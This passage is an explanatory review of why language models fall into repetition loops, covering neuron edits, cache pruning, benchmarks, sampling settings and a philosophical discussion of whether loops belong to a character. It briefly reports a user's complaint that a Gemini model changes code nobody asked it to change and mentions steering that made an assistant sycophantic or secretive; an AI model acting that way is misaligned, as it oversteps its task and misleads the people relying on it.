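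For their main test, the researchers settled on one edit for each model before generating the new runs. In E2B, they reversed the layer-10 neuron slightly less strongly than before and amplified a neuron in layer 12. In two of the other models, they set neurons to zero. The 26B model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, so they disabled three of its 3,840 experts. As a control, they made five random edits per model, each changing the same number of neurons or experts in the same layers with the same operation.

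| Model | Parts edited | Loops in 96 runs, unedited | Selected edit | Random edits, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 6 | 1 | 4.6 |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 18 | 2 | 14.6 |
| 26B | 3 experts | 9 | 6 | 5.6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 13 | 3 | 8.6 |
| Total | | 46 | 12 | 33.4 |

The evidence is strongest for E4B, where the selected edit beat all five random edits both with and without written reasoning. The selected edit also beat all five for 31B with reasoning and for E2B without it. In the 26B model, disabling three random experts worked about as well as disabling the selected ones.

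These edits had little measurable effect on the models' other abilities, although E2B again finished fewer answers. On three general tests that hadn't influenced the selection, none of the twelve score changes was large enough to rule out chance.

The new prompts were also fairly close to the old ones. All 46 loops came from four prompts that reworded earlier requests. The two new requests, for the US states and the chemical elements, caused no loops even in the unedited models. The results therefore provide little evidence about loops in other kinds of text.

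### Why the edits don't reveal one loop circuit

A circuit is a set of connected parts that together perform one function. If all loops came from the same circuit, mostly the same neurons should rank highest each time. Lazaridis and colleagues checked this on six loops from E4B and six from 31B. For loops from the same prompt, the lists of the top 100 neurons overlapped by about 10% in E4B and 20% in 31B. The layer with the strongest effect never matched the one they had edited.

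Edits to the 31B model also indicate that the neurons that matter for looping are partly specific to each prompt. Its loops about the series *Firefly* tended to end up repeating the title "The Message", and those about *The Wire* repeated "The Detail". Removing only neurons that ranked high for both prompts left at least 9 loops in 64 runs, compared with 13 before the edit. Removing 1,000 neurons chosen for *Firefly* and 100 chosen for *The Wire* left none.

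High activity during a loop isn't enough to identify an expert as the cause. In the loop the researchers examined in the 26B model, the router used each of the three selected experts for under 6% of tokens before the loop and over 60% inside it. But disabling these experts worked no better than disabling random ones, so they may have been responding to the repeated text.

The successful edits show that particular neurons can influence whether a loop forms. In E4B, editing three of the 430,080 neurons made a large difference with the sampler unchanged, while random edits of the same size did not. Part of the cause is therefore in the learned probabilities, but this doesn't mean that those neurons contain the loop. Changing a signal early in a long text can redirect everything after it, and several different changes may have the same result.

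### Fewer loops but unfinished answers

Preventing exact repetition didn't always help a model finish its answer. Lazaridis and colleagues ran longer tests of the two largest Gemma models without a repetition penalty. In the 26B model, the edits reduced exact loops from 17 to 6 of 48 runs, but runs of endless self-correction rose from 17 to 29 and finished answers fell from 14 to 9. In the 31B model, exact loops fell from 24 to 10 of 48 runs, while endless self-correction rose from 6 to 26 and finished answers fell from 16 to 10.

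The researchers then tried to stop the self-correction in the 26B model by disabling experts that were active during it. This created new loops in five of eight runs on a prompt about Pokémon that had caused none before. The model may need the same experts for ordinary checking. If so, disabling them to prevent endless self-correction would also impair useful checking.

Lazaridis and colleagues also compared neuron editing to Antidoom, Liquid AI's method of training on the points where loops begin. Their edit reversed 100 neurons in one layer. They tested both methods on Qwen3.5-4B at a temperature of 0.01, which is almost greedy, with 400 prompts that neither method had used before. The counts below come from Liquid AI's loop detector.

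| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | Looping outputs | Finished outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 181 | 95 |
| 100 neurons reversed | 104 | 166 |
| Antidoom, stopped early | 0 | 189 |

Antidoom removed every detected loop, but 113 of the 181 outputs that had looped still reached the 4,000-token limit. The edit removed the repetition from 111 outputs, 54 of which did not finish. Some of the unfinished answers may have been making progress and needed more tokens, while others may have been rewording the same point.

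Antidoom's results also depend on when training stops and how much data is available. After a full pass through the training data, 26 outputs still looped, and accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems had fallen from 88% to 15%. With Gemma's E4B, the method produced about a tenth as many training pairs, and the model looped in 18 of 96 runs both before and after training.

### Pruning the loop from the stored context

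Another way to interrupt a loop is to change which earlier tokens the network can attend to. *LoopGuard* does this through the key-value cache, the memory in which a program keeps two lists of numbers for each earlier token. An attention head compares its current query *q* with the stored key *k*ᵢ of each token and uses the result to weight the stored values *v*ᵢ:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{j\in S}\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i v_i$$

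Here *d* is the length of the key, and *S* is the set of tokens still in the cache. If a program removes a token from *S*, the head can no longer copy from it, even though the token remains in the text the user sees.

In a loop, some attention heads concentrate on the repeated words at the end of the text. Many models compute attention using the distance between tokens, not their absolute positions. After one full cycle, the queries, keys and distances are therefore nearly the same, which makes the attention nearly the same too. This helps explain why the model's predictions hardly change from one repetition to the next.

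LoopGuard checks the last 256 tokens for low variety, high compressibility and a run of very confident predictions. If at least two of these signs appear and the repetition persists, it removes the repeated section from the cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens, which usually contain instructions, a sparse sample of the older text, and some recent text from outside the loop. Generation then continues with the same weights.

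*LoopGuard* tested this on prompts designed to cause loops, using greedy decoding and two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B. With the full cache, 93.5% to 100% of outputs looped, depending on the model and task, compared with 1.3% to 2.7% with LoopGuard. Pruning the cache without waiting for signs of a loop still left 79.8% of outputs looping, so a smaller cache alone doesn't explain the improvement.

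These rates probably overstate how completely LoopGuard deals with loops. The test counted an output as a loop only if it had low variety, was highly compressible and ran almost to the limit of 2,500 tokens, and LoopGuard monitors the first two with the same thresholds. It isn't designed to catch loops that keep changing their wording. The loop tests didn't score whether the finished answers were correct, but on a separate set of questions about long documents, LoopGuard scored 53.6 out of 100, compared with 50.5 for the full cache, so pruning did no visible harm there.

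*LoopGuard* also attributes the persistence of loops partly to reusing the cache. A full cache can't be a separate cause, because it holds the same numbers the network would compute by rereading the text. But discarding tokens from the cache to save memory can make loops more common. The H2O method keeps the tokens that have received the most attention, which in a loop are often the repeated ones. On one of the two tasks, it raised Qwen's loop rate from 93.5% to 99.8% and Llama's from 94.7% to 100%.

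Pruning the repeated text has a large effect, which is good evidence that access to that text sustains the loop. The effect doesn't show which attention heads are responsible, because pruning changes the context for all of them at once.

### Repetition without writing from left to right

Repetition can also arise in a model that doesn't choose its words one after another. In *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied ELF, a family of diffusion models. ELF starts with random numbers at every position of a text, refines all positions together over many steps, and turns the result into words only at the end. At each step, the network also receives its previous prediction of the finished text, a technique called self-conditioning.

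When the smallest ELF model wrote without a prompt, an average of 7.28% of the four-word strings in each text had already appeared earlier in it. This is milder than an endless loop, but 90% of the texts were more repetitive than 95% of human-written news articles.

To test whether the feedback was responsible, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the previous prediction by a number between 0 and 1 before feeding it back, and kept everything else fixed. Repetition increased with the strength of the feedback. A separate model trained without self-conditioning hardly repeated itself.

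They explain the effect by treating the feedback as a process that settles towards a fixed point. If *u*ₖ is the average prediction after *k* steps and *u*∞ is the point it approaches, then near that point

$$u_k - u_\infty = \sum_i \mu_i^k\,c_i\,v_i$$

where *v*ᵢ are directions, *c*ᵢ are the starting distances along them, and each μᵢ is a number between 0 and 1. If μ is 0.9 in one direction and 0.5 in another, 35% of the first distance remains after ten steps but only 0.1% of the second. Before long, nearly all the remaining difference lies along a single direction. This calculation simplifies the network, but the researchers also measured its feedback and found that one direction became increasingly dominant as repetition set in.

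They estimated a repetition direction *d* from 4,096 generated texts. To do this, they subtracted the average feedback in the least repetitive quarter from that in the most repetitive quarter and scaled the result to length 1. They then subtracted half of *d* from the feedback at every step. The share of repeated four-word strings fell from 7.28% to 4.48%, and a measure of grammar hardly changed. Random directions, and directions calculated after shuffling the repetition scores, didn't reliably reduce repetition. The method also reduced repetition in two other diffusion models, LangFlow and Plaid, although each needed its own direction.

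The fix is only partial, since 74% of the smallest model's texts still exceeded the level set by the news articles. The experiments on the feedback are nevertheless strong evidence about the cause. An induction head that copies words the sampler has already picked can't explain ELF's repetition, because ELF picks no words until the last step. Earlier predictions shape later ones in both kinds of model, but ELF feeds back unfinished internal predictions instead of written text.

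## Loops observed in released models

Experiments on a single network can show what makes it loop, but not how often the models people use loop. Duan and colleagues ran 20 open models themselves and tested six others through their developers' online services. They built their benchmark, LoopBench, from 700 tasks chosen because such tasks provoke loops, so its loop rates are far higher than a user would see in ordinary work.

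Three of the seven kinds of task are long arithmetic, such as computing a square root or a long division to hundreds of decimal places. The other four are recursive puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi or a puzzle about a circle of people who each say who else is lying. Every prompt includes an instruction to show every step. For comparison, the researchers used the 30 AIME problems from 2025 and 200 graduate-level questions from the SuperGPQA test.

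The study counted two kinds of loop. A digit loop is a string of digits that repeats for more than 500 tokens in total. A sentence loop repeats one or more whole sentences. The 20 open models ran at a temperature of 0.6 with a repetition penalty of 1.1.

| Model | AIME 2025 | SuperGPQA | LoopBench: digit loops | LoopBench: sentence loops | LoopBench: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.7% | 7.5% | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
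| Phi-4-reasoning | 3.3% | 3.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 1.0% | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0% | 0.5% | 24.8% | 0.6% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

On the AIME problems, only four models looped more than once in 30 answers, and all four had trained on text from DeepSeek-R1. On LoopBench, every model looped at least sometimes. The Gemini and Claude models had the lowest rates, but they ran at their developers' default settings, so the comparison with the open models doesn't control for sampling settings. All the models in the test date from 2025 or earlier.

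Digit loops occurred in every type of model, while sentence loops occurred mostly in reasoning models. No more than 3% of answers from the instruction-tuned models had a sentence loop. The six models tested through online services let users switch written reasoning on or off, and sentence loops were more common in all six with it on, though for Gemini and Claude the difference was only two answers in 700.

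When gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, divided 1 by 193, it correctly found that the remainder returns to 1 after 192 steps, so the decimals repeat every 192 places. But when it wrote out the decimals, it started repeating a block of about 25 digits.

Some LoopBench tasks are faulty, which makes the rates harder to interpret. One asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer ends in 700 zeros and could count as a digit loop. Another asks for an 18-disk Tower of Hanoi solution in which disks 1 and 2 each move only once, which is impossible. If disk 1 is the largest, disk 2 has to move out of its way and then back on top of it. If disk 1 is the smallest, it has to move twice before disk 3 can move. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote that the task might be impossible as stated, then went back to the wording of the problem.

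### Looping at different temperatures

Duan and colleagues ran the open models at three settings. The table shows the share of LoopBench answers with either kind of loop.

| Model | *T* = 0.1 | *T* = 0.6 | *T* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92% | 62% | 19% |
| QwQ-32B | 46% | 30% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 29% | 11% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 53% | 41% | 48% |

Looping usually fell as the temperature rose, but Phi-4-reasoning's digit loops rose from 20% to 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures, while its sentence loops fell from 33% to 9%. The higher-temperature settings also allowed more candidate tokens at each step, so these results don't isolate the effect of temperature.

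A high temperature seems to work better against sentence loops than against digit loops. One different word can lead a chain of reasoning to a new approach, but after one different digit in a long decimal expansion, the model has no new approach to take and can still copy the recent digits.

### Developers' advice on temperature

Several developers warn in their documentation that their models can loop. DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 for DeepSeek-R1, ideally 0.6, to prevent "endless repetitions or incoherent outputs". It reports that its own website and app ran the May 2025 version at 0.6. Pipis and colleagues cite similar guidance for QwQ-32B, and the Qwen team gives much the same advice for Qwen3.

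Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at its default of 1 for all Gemini 3 models. It warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning.

Training determines how far apart a model's logits are, so a model with a recommended temperature of 1 doesn't necessarily need more randomness than one with a recommended temperature of 0.6. If the first model's logits are spread 1.67 times as widely as the second's, the two models give the same probabilities at those temperatures.

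These instructions are good evidence that developers know about loops at low temperatures, but not of how often the loops occur. In the independent tests of Gemini 3 on code for 3D objects, the Flash models reasoned longer at temperature 0, but quality didn't clearly drop for Flash or Pro. In *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, a post on Google's developer forum, a programmer complains that at the default temperature of 1 the model changes code that nobody asked it to change. This is one person's impression, and the post includes no comparison of outputs.

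Google has since begun to remove the temperature setting. The software developer Vincent Schmalbach reports from the company's migration guide that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore any temperature, top-p or top-k value in a request, and that future generations will return an error instead. If that plan applies to Gemini 4 Argon, which Google (2026) released on October 13 as its most capable model, users can't set its temperature.

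Users can still choose a "thinking level". This setting controls how long a model may work on its hidden draft, not how randomly it picks each word (Economist Writing Every Day, *Temperature vs thinking level for LLM products*, 2026).

When a developer fixes a model's sampling settings, users cannot cause loops by lowering the temperature. But if the model still loops, only the developer can run the most direct test of the sampler's role, which is to give the model the same text at several temperatures.

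### Do larger models loop less?

Duan and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size and its loop rate, and concluded that loops come from the way models generate text rather than from limited capacity. Pipis and colleagues did find a link on AIME problems, where the smallest DeepSeek-distilled Qwen model looped about twice as often as the largest. Counting the two kinds of loop separately removes most of the disagreement.

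| Model | Digit loops | Sentence loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |

In LoopBench results at a temperature of 0.6, larger models had fewer sentence loops in both the distilled and Qwen3 families. Digit loops showed no steady trend with size in the distilled models, but in Qwen3 they became more common with size at all three temperatures. The two trends in Qwen3 cancel out, so its total hardly changes with size.

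AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so solving the problems seldom requires writing hundreds of digits. The loops that Pipis and colleagues counted were therefore probably mostly repeated statements, which become rarer as models get larger in both studies. Pipis and colleagues also used greedy decoding, which produces more loops and makes differences between models easier to detect. Duan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a repetition penalty, and the 7B and 32B distilled models each looped on only two of their 30 AIME problems.

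Training also affects how often a model loops, so comparisons across families can hide the effect of size. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B looped on 15% of LoopBench tasks, half the rate of the much larger Qwen3-32B. Size may still make a difference between models trained the same way.

### What happens before a sentence loop

Duan and colleagues found that a model can repeat the same few ideas in different words before it starts repeating text word for word. Typical sentences from this stage include "Wait, let me think differently" and "This is getting too complicated". They compared 50 looping answers with 50 others and found that words such as "But" and "Wait" were unusually frequent just before exact repetition began. The model also attended more to these words at that point.

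Words such as "Wait" mark places where many continuations are plausible. If the most probable continuation is a step that has already failed, another "Wait" leads back to it. But the words may not cause the loops, because a hard problem could produce more of both. To test this, researchers would have to remove or replace the words in the same text and measure whether loops become less likely.

Once exact repetition begins, the next-token probabilities quickly concentrate on one token, and the network's activations for the same word become almost identical from one cycle to the next. Duan and colleagues attribute the persistence of loops to a "V-shaped" attention pattern, in which the model attends mainly to the first few tokens and the most recent ones. When the recent text consists of copies, most of what the model attends to supports another copy.

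The V-shaped pattern also occurs in ordinary text, so it can't start a loop by itself. The researchers measured attention without changing it, so they couldn't tell whether the pattern sustains the loop or only accompanies it. The LoopGuard experiments are stronger evidence that recent copies help sustain loops, because removing those copies from the stored context ended most loops.

#### Predicting a loop

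The early circling suggests that a program could predict a sentence loop before any text repeats. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish looping from normal text by the network's internal numbers. It gives each new sentence a score *x*ᵢ, and a running total adds up the scores:

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

Here *r* is the average score of normal text. If *r* is −1, five sentences in a row with a score of 1 raise the total from 0 to 10. A single such sentence raises it only to 2, and two sentences with a score of −2 then bring it back to 0. The program warns when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences, so one odd sentence doesn't trigger a warning.

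Across eight models, the method gave an early warning for 64% to 76% of loops, on average 37 to 51 sentences before the repetition. It also gave a false alarm in 24% to 34% of normal answers, so some of the early warnings may have occurred by chance.

The false alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where loops are rare. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the detector caught 74% of the answers that looped and gave a false alarm in 24% of the rest. At those rates, if 1% of 10,000 answers looped, the detector would give 74 correct warnings and 2,376 false ones, so only about 3% of its warnings would be correct.

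#### Interrupting a loop with a sentence

The researchers also tried to end loops by inserting an instruction into the model's reasoning, such as "Conclude now and provide the answer." They tested 50 sentence loops per model under greedy decoding. When they inserted the instruction after three repetitions, the reasoning finished within 4,000 tokens in 58% to 82% of the answers. Inserting it at the early warning instead raised the share by 2 to 8 percentage points, or one to four answers in 50. With digit loops, 58% to 80% finished.

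Inserting an instruction into the text can end many loops, even under greedy decoding and with the same network. The result doesn't show whether the instruction's meaning mattered, because any new sentence would also have interrupted the repetition. Inserting an irrelevant sentence of the same length would test this. The reported rates count only whether the reasoning ended, and a finished answer may still be wrong.

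### Lists that run out of facts

Loops are also common when a prompt requires more facts than a model can recall. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, studied this in models from 2024 and earlier, including Pythia, Llama 2 and Llama 3. They wrote 95 prompts that each begin a list of 25 items, with at most 15 correct answers. For example, one begins a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five colours. They counted how many of the items each model generated were correct, invented or repeated.

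Smaller models mostly repeated earlier items, while larger ones invented more. From smaller to larger Pythia models, the average number of repeated items fell from 16.4 to 9.7, and the number of invented ones rose from 2.9 to 6.2. More training had a similar effect, as did instruction tuning in most cases. The trend remained when the prompt didn't give a number.

Within a single list, the models usually gave correct items first, then invented ones, then repeats. Part of this order is expected, because an item can't be a repeat until it has appeared once, and the correct answers soon run out. The shift from invented items to repeats is more informative, because a model could in principle keep inventing new items.

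Raising the temperature reduced repetition but produced more invented facts and fewer correct ones. A test that counted only loops would have scored this as an improvement. Ivgi and colleagues call repetition and invention "fallback behaviors" under uncertainty, by which they mean that the model lacks knowledge. As in the graph puzzle, a lack of knowledge can cause repetition through the probabilities alone, because probability is spread over many new names and each can be less likely than an item already on the list.

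#### Gemma 4 and the episodes of *The Wire*

The Gemma 4 models, released in 2026, still fall into repetition loops. Lazaridis and colleagues asked them to list all 60 episodes of *The Wire*, at a temperature of 0.7 and without a repetition penalty. With a limit of 1,536 tokens, the 31B model looped in five of eight runs when it wrote out its reasoning first and in none when it answered directly.

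In the longer run in which the 31B model wrote "I am looping" and carried on, it spent thousands of tokens on a single episode title. It gave the sixth episode of the first season as "The Detail", rejected this, and kept returning to the question. "The Detail" is the second episode, and the sixth has the same title as the series. Other runs repeated sentences such as "I must be hallucinating" and "Let me start over" until they reached the limit. The loop detector missed these runs because the wording kept changing.

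Raising the length limit from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens didn't reduce looping on the three list prompts that most often caused it. The unedited 31B model had detectable loops in about 13 of 24 runs at each limit. If the model had only needed more space to complete its answers, more runs should have finished at the higher limit.

The larger models finished less often on the same three prompts. The two small Gemma models finished at least 46 of 48 runs in every long test, while the unedited 26B and 31B models finished at most a third of theirs without a repetition penalty. A finished list could still be wrong, as when the smallest model repeated "Volans". The larger models spent more of their text checking answers, but checking doesn't help a model produce a title it hasn't learned.

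Whether larger models get stuck less often depends on the task. On AIME problems, a larger model is more likely to find the next step, which ends the search. When a model lists titles it only partly recalls, repeated checking can keep it from accepting a wrong answer and moving on.

### Loops that sound like distress

Some loops attract public attention because of their content. In August 2025, users shared a transcript in which Google's Gemini, after failing at a programming task, wrote "I am a disgrace" dozens of times. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, replied on X that this was an infinite looping bug that the company was working to fix.

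"Bug" could mean a fault in the sampler, in the learned probabilities or in the software around the model. Researchers would need the sampler settings and the full preceding text to tell these apart, and shared transcripts usually include neither. Ivgi and colleagues point out that commercial products also add checks around a model. Their output can therefore differ from what the network alone would produce.

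Transcripts shared on social media don't reliably show how often loops sound like distress, because people are more likely to post a page of self-reproach than a page of commas. If one loop in 1,000 sounded distressed and users posted only those, every loop on social media would sound distressed.

Duan and colleagues give the prompt and repeated text for a milder case, in which Qwen3-32B looped while working on a puzzle. In the puzzle, twelve people each make a statement, and the solver has to work out who is lying. The repeated passage begins with "I'm at a loss", followed by a claim that there are two valid solutions and the conclusion that a mistake is more likely because this is a puzzle.

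The puzzle does have two solutions, depending on whether L, who says that at least eight people are lying, is telling the truth. If L is telling the truth, the other statements make exactly eight people liars. If L is lying, there are seven liars, which makes L's statement false. The model's text correctly gives four truth-tellers in one solution and five in the other.

The model had therefore produced the answer before it began to loop. Most puzzles of this kind have a single solution, and so do most worked examples a model could learn from. This may be why the model kept labeling the correct result an error and resuming the search. Stating in the prompt that there might be more than one solution would test this explanation.

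## Whether a loop can be attributed to an agent or a character

Qwen3-32B's puzzle loop is easy to describe as if a person had written it. One could say that the model believed the puzzle had one answer, wanted to find it, and lost heart. The value of such an intentional description depends on what it predicts, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett worked out a way to judge that value.

### Three ways to predict a system

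*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict the moves of a chess computer. Someone taking the physical stance works out what will happen from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. Someone taking the design stance follows its program and assumes that every part works as it should. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the machine as a rational player, works out the best move given its goals, the rules and the information it has about the board, and expects the machine to make that move.

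The intentional stance is most useful when the other two are impractical. Even in 1971, the best chess programs were so complex that their own designers couldn't predict their moves from the code. But the intentional stance assumes a good design, so it gives wrong predictions where the design is weak or something breaks. Dennett says only the physical stance can predict a malfunction. In *True Believers* (1981), he gives the example of an alarm clock. Anyone can predict from its setting when it will ring, unless someone has pumped it full of liquid helium.

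One person can switch between stances toward a chess computer without contradiction, thinking about its goals when playing against it, its design when trying to improve it, and its wiring when repairing it.

Explaining behaviour by attributing aims is worthless if it only restates what everyone already knew. Dennett imagines someone claiming that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The claim correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but whoever made it chose the desire to match what they already knew the lectern would do. Saying that a looping model wants to repeat itself has the same fault.

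Dennett holds that if the intentional stance predicts something's behaviour reliably and in detail, that thing really has beliefs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the stance only as a practical strategy and denies that its success is evidence of real beliefs. This disagreement doesn't need to be settled for loops, because it is enough to ask whether describing them in terms of aims helps to predict them.

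The stance is harder to apply to language models than to people or animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives two reasons. A change in the preceding text easily changes what a model seems to believe, and a model may treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part in it.

### Simulators, roles and personas

The agent behind a language model's text could be the network or the character that the text presents. In the 2022 essay "Simulators", the pseudonymous writer janus described the network as a simulator that can produce many characters without being any of them. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds similarly described a chatbot as playing a role, which lets people talk about the character's beliefs without claiming that the network has them.

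Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply this idea to current assistants. A network that learns to continue stories has to model what the people in them believe and want. In one of their examples, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and the network continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference. Later training selects and refines one character, which they call the Assistant. They consider it risky to attribute beliefs to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with characters in a novel.

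Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. At one extreme, the network could have its own aims and only play the character. At the other, it could have no aims and run the character as an operating system runs a program.

Keeling and Street (2026) argue in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that such characters may plausibly have real beliefs, desires and intentions, because no other description predicts a conversation as efficiently, accurately and robustly. They take no position on whether the characters are conscious.

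The philosopher Jonathan Birch, Keeling and Street's main opponent, considers a lasting character an illusion. Computers in different cities may process successive steps of a conversation, and only the written record connects them. Keeling and Street reply that the character emerges from the exchange between user and model and isn't inside any one computer. The philosopher David Chalmers also ties the user's conversational partner to the conversation thread in the abstract of his Simons Foundation seminar, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He calls this partner a quasi-agent, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

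On Keeling and Street's account, a long loop is unlikely to involve a character, because they locate the character in a process in which user and model keep predicting each other. A loop can run for thousands of tokens without user input, which means this process has stopped.

Even when a model is clearly playing a character, the network's default behavior may explain much of what the character does. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models act out characters in 40 stories and compared each character's choices at 3,846 decision points with what the same model produced without the persona. The model's default was already acceptable for the persona in about three-quarters of cases, and was more cautious in the rest.

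Researchers could use the same comparison for loops by giving a model one difficult problem with an anxious persona, a cheerful persona and no persona. If the wording changed but the loop rate didn't, the persona would explain only the wording.

### The case against attributing a loop to a character

The argument against attribution combines a principle with four observations:

1. A description by aims is justified only if it predicts better than an equally simple description without them.
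2. A different sampler can end a loop while the model continues to write as the same character.
3. Strings of random words also become more probable as they repeat, although no character has a reason to say them.
4. The loop serves no aim that the character shows elsewhere.
5. Small edits to a network, chosen without any reference to aims, make loops rarer.

If all this is right, self-reinforcement explains why a loop continues, and a character adds nothing to the explanation.

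The principle has to compare a description by aims with an equally simple rival. A complete list of the network's probabilities, together with the sampler, predicts every output, and no description by aims could improve on that. For a loop, the fair rival is a short rule, such as "copy the last passage again". Dennett discusses a similar case, which he credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick. Martians with perfect physics could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares, but they would still miss the real fact that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market.

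Repetition reinforces even random words. This is the best evidence in the argument because it shows that a repeated passage can sustain itself without a character. A character could still contribute when there is one.

The evidence from samplers is less direct because the largest effects came from GPT-2, which had no trained character to compare across samplers. To show that changing an assistant's sampler affects looping but not character, researchers would need to measure its personality under both samplers.

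Loops plausibly serve no aim, but this is hard to establish because an interpreter can always invent one afterwards. A safer claim is that no aim known in advance predicts the loop. For example, an assistant that seems to be trying to finish a list of episodes gets no closer to finishing it by repeating a title.

The neuron edits are the weakest evidence, because a small edit might also change a character's aims. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which adding a direction to a network's activations made the assistant more sycophantic or secretive. To support the argument, an edit would have to stop loops without changing the personality. Lazaridis and colleagues tested their edited Gemma models on instruction-following, factual questions and maths, none of which measures personality.

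### The character needs a sampler too

Every output depends on the sampler, including the outputs that reveal a character. If a loop can't be attributed to a character because a different sampler removes it, then politeness can't be either, since a polite assistant writes gibberish at a high enough temperature.

This objection is correct, so the sampler results aren't enough to support the argument. Comparing how a trait and a loop respond to a range of settings is more informative. Suppose an assistant stays polite at every temperature from 0 to 1, but its loop disappears above 0.6. A description of the character would then predict the politeness across the whole range, but not the loop. Some loops would be as stable as the politeness. Phi-4-reasoning's digit loops, for instance, became more common at higher temperatures. The sampler results don't rule out a character for those loops, though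 a string of repeated digits is no reason to assume one.

Researchers can also look for preferences in the probabilities themselves, which don't depend on the sampler. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between two tasks, with heads for a probability exercise and tails for a program to poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference for the harmless task held across 50 versions of the message, which also varied the side of the coin assigned to that task. Before it was trained as an assistant, the same network usually gave each side about 50%.

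A similar test could show whether a preference affects a loop. Researchers would give the network the same repeated passage several times but change the task that follows it, using tasks the assistant usually prefers in some versions and tasks it usually avoids in others. The probability of leaving the loop should differ between these versions if the assistant's preferences matter, and stay about the same if only the repeated copies of the passage matter.

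### Getting stuck and staying stuck

Loops are more common when a model has trouble making progress. Duan and colleagues found that remarks such as "I think I cannot solve it" often come shortly before a loop. They call the model unwilling to stop, and Pipis and colleagues use the term "risk aversion". These researchers know how the networks work, so their wording might reflect something that a purely mechanical description leaves out.

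Describing a model as "stuck" can be useful for explaining how a loop starts. If the model is stuck, loops should be more common on hard problems, a hint should prevent some of them, and failed attempts should come first. The persona view can also predict the wording. People who are stuck write that they are starting over and reproach themselves, so a network that simulates a human-like assistant should do the same. Marks and colleagues give this explanation for why Gemini models sometimes express extreme distress over difficult programming tasks. They also cite a report by Google's Gemini team that Gemini 2.5 Pro's expressions of panic while playing Pokémon tended to accompany worse reasoning.

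Even exact repetition can suit a character. In the film *The Shining*, a writer who is losing his mind types the same sentence over and over. A network trained on many stories about breakdowns could give a repeated sentence a higher probability because it is portraying a breakdown.

Still, a loop can often be explained more simply than by saying the model is stuck. In the graph puzzle, the apparent "risk aversion" arose because the correct step's probability was divided among several candidates, which involves no attitude to risk. Calling a model stuck is also sometimes wrong, as with the Phi-4 reasoning models, which looped more on easy problems, often after they had found the answer.

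Once a model has begun repeating text exactly, describing it as stuck or distressed adds nothing to the explanation. Duan and colleagues found that by then the next-token probabilities concentrate on one token, whether the loop is made of digits or sentences. Copying explains this in both cases, whereas a character's despair might explain it only in a loop of something like self-reproach.

In one study, classifiers used the network's activations to distinguish loops already under way from normal text with at least 99% accuracy. The network is therefore in a distinct internal state during a loop, but this isn't evidence of a distinct state of mind, because repeated input would change the activations whether or not a character was involved.

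Duan and colleagues explain persistence differently, saying that the text acts as "a logical premise for its own recurrence". But strings of random words also reinforce themselves, and they contain no claim that could serve as a premise.

Loops that don't repeat verbatim are a better case for intentional description. In the largest Gemma model's endless self-correction, the wording changed while the model kept returning to the same doubtful episode title. The description "it keeps checking a title that it can't recall" predicts this well, whereas a rule for copying strings predicts it poorly. The description applies whatever words the model uses, much as "he is ordering 500 shares" covers every way of placing the order. The loop may still be explained by the network's knowledge and not by a character. If no title is probable enough to end the search, and another round of checking always is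 probable enough to follow, the model will loop whether the assistant sounds anxious or calm.

### Models that remark on their own loops

The Gemma model that wrote "I am looping" is a harder case for the argument, because it accurately described its own output. People with a compulsion can also know that they are repeating an action, see no point in it, and be unable to stop. Nobody concludes from this that there is no person there, so a loop that serves no aim could still belong to an agent.

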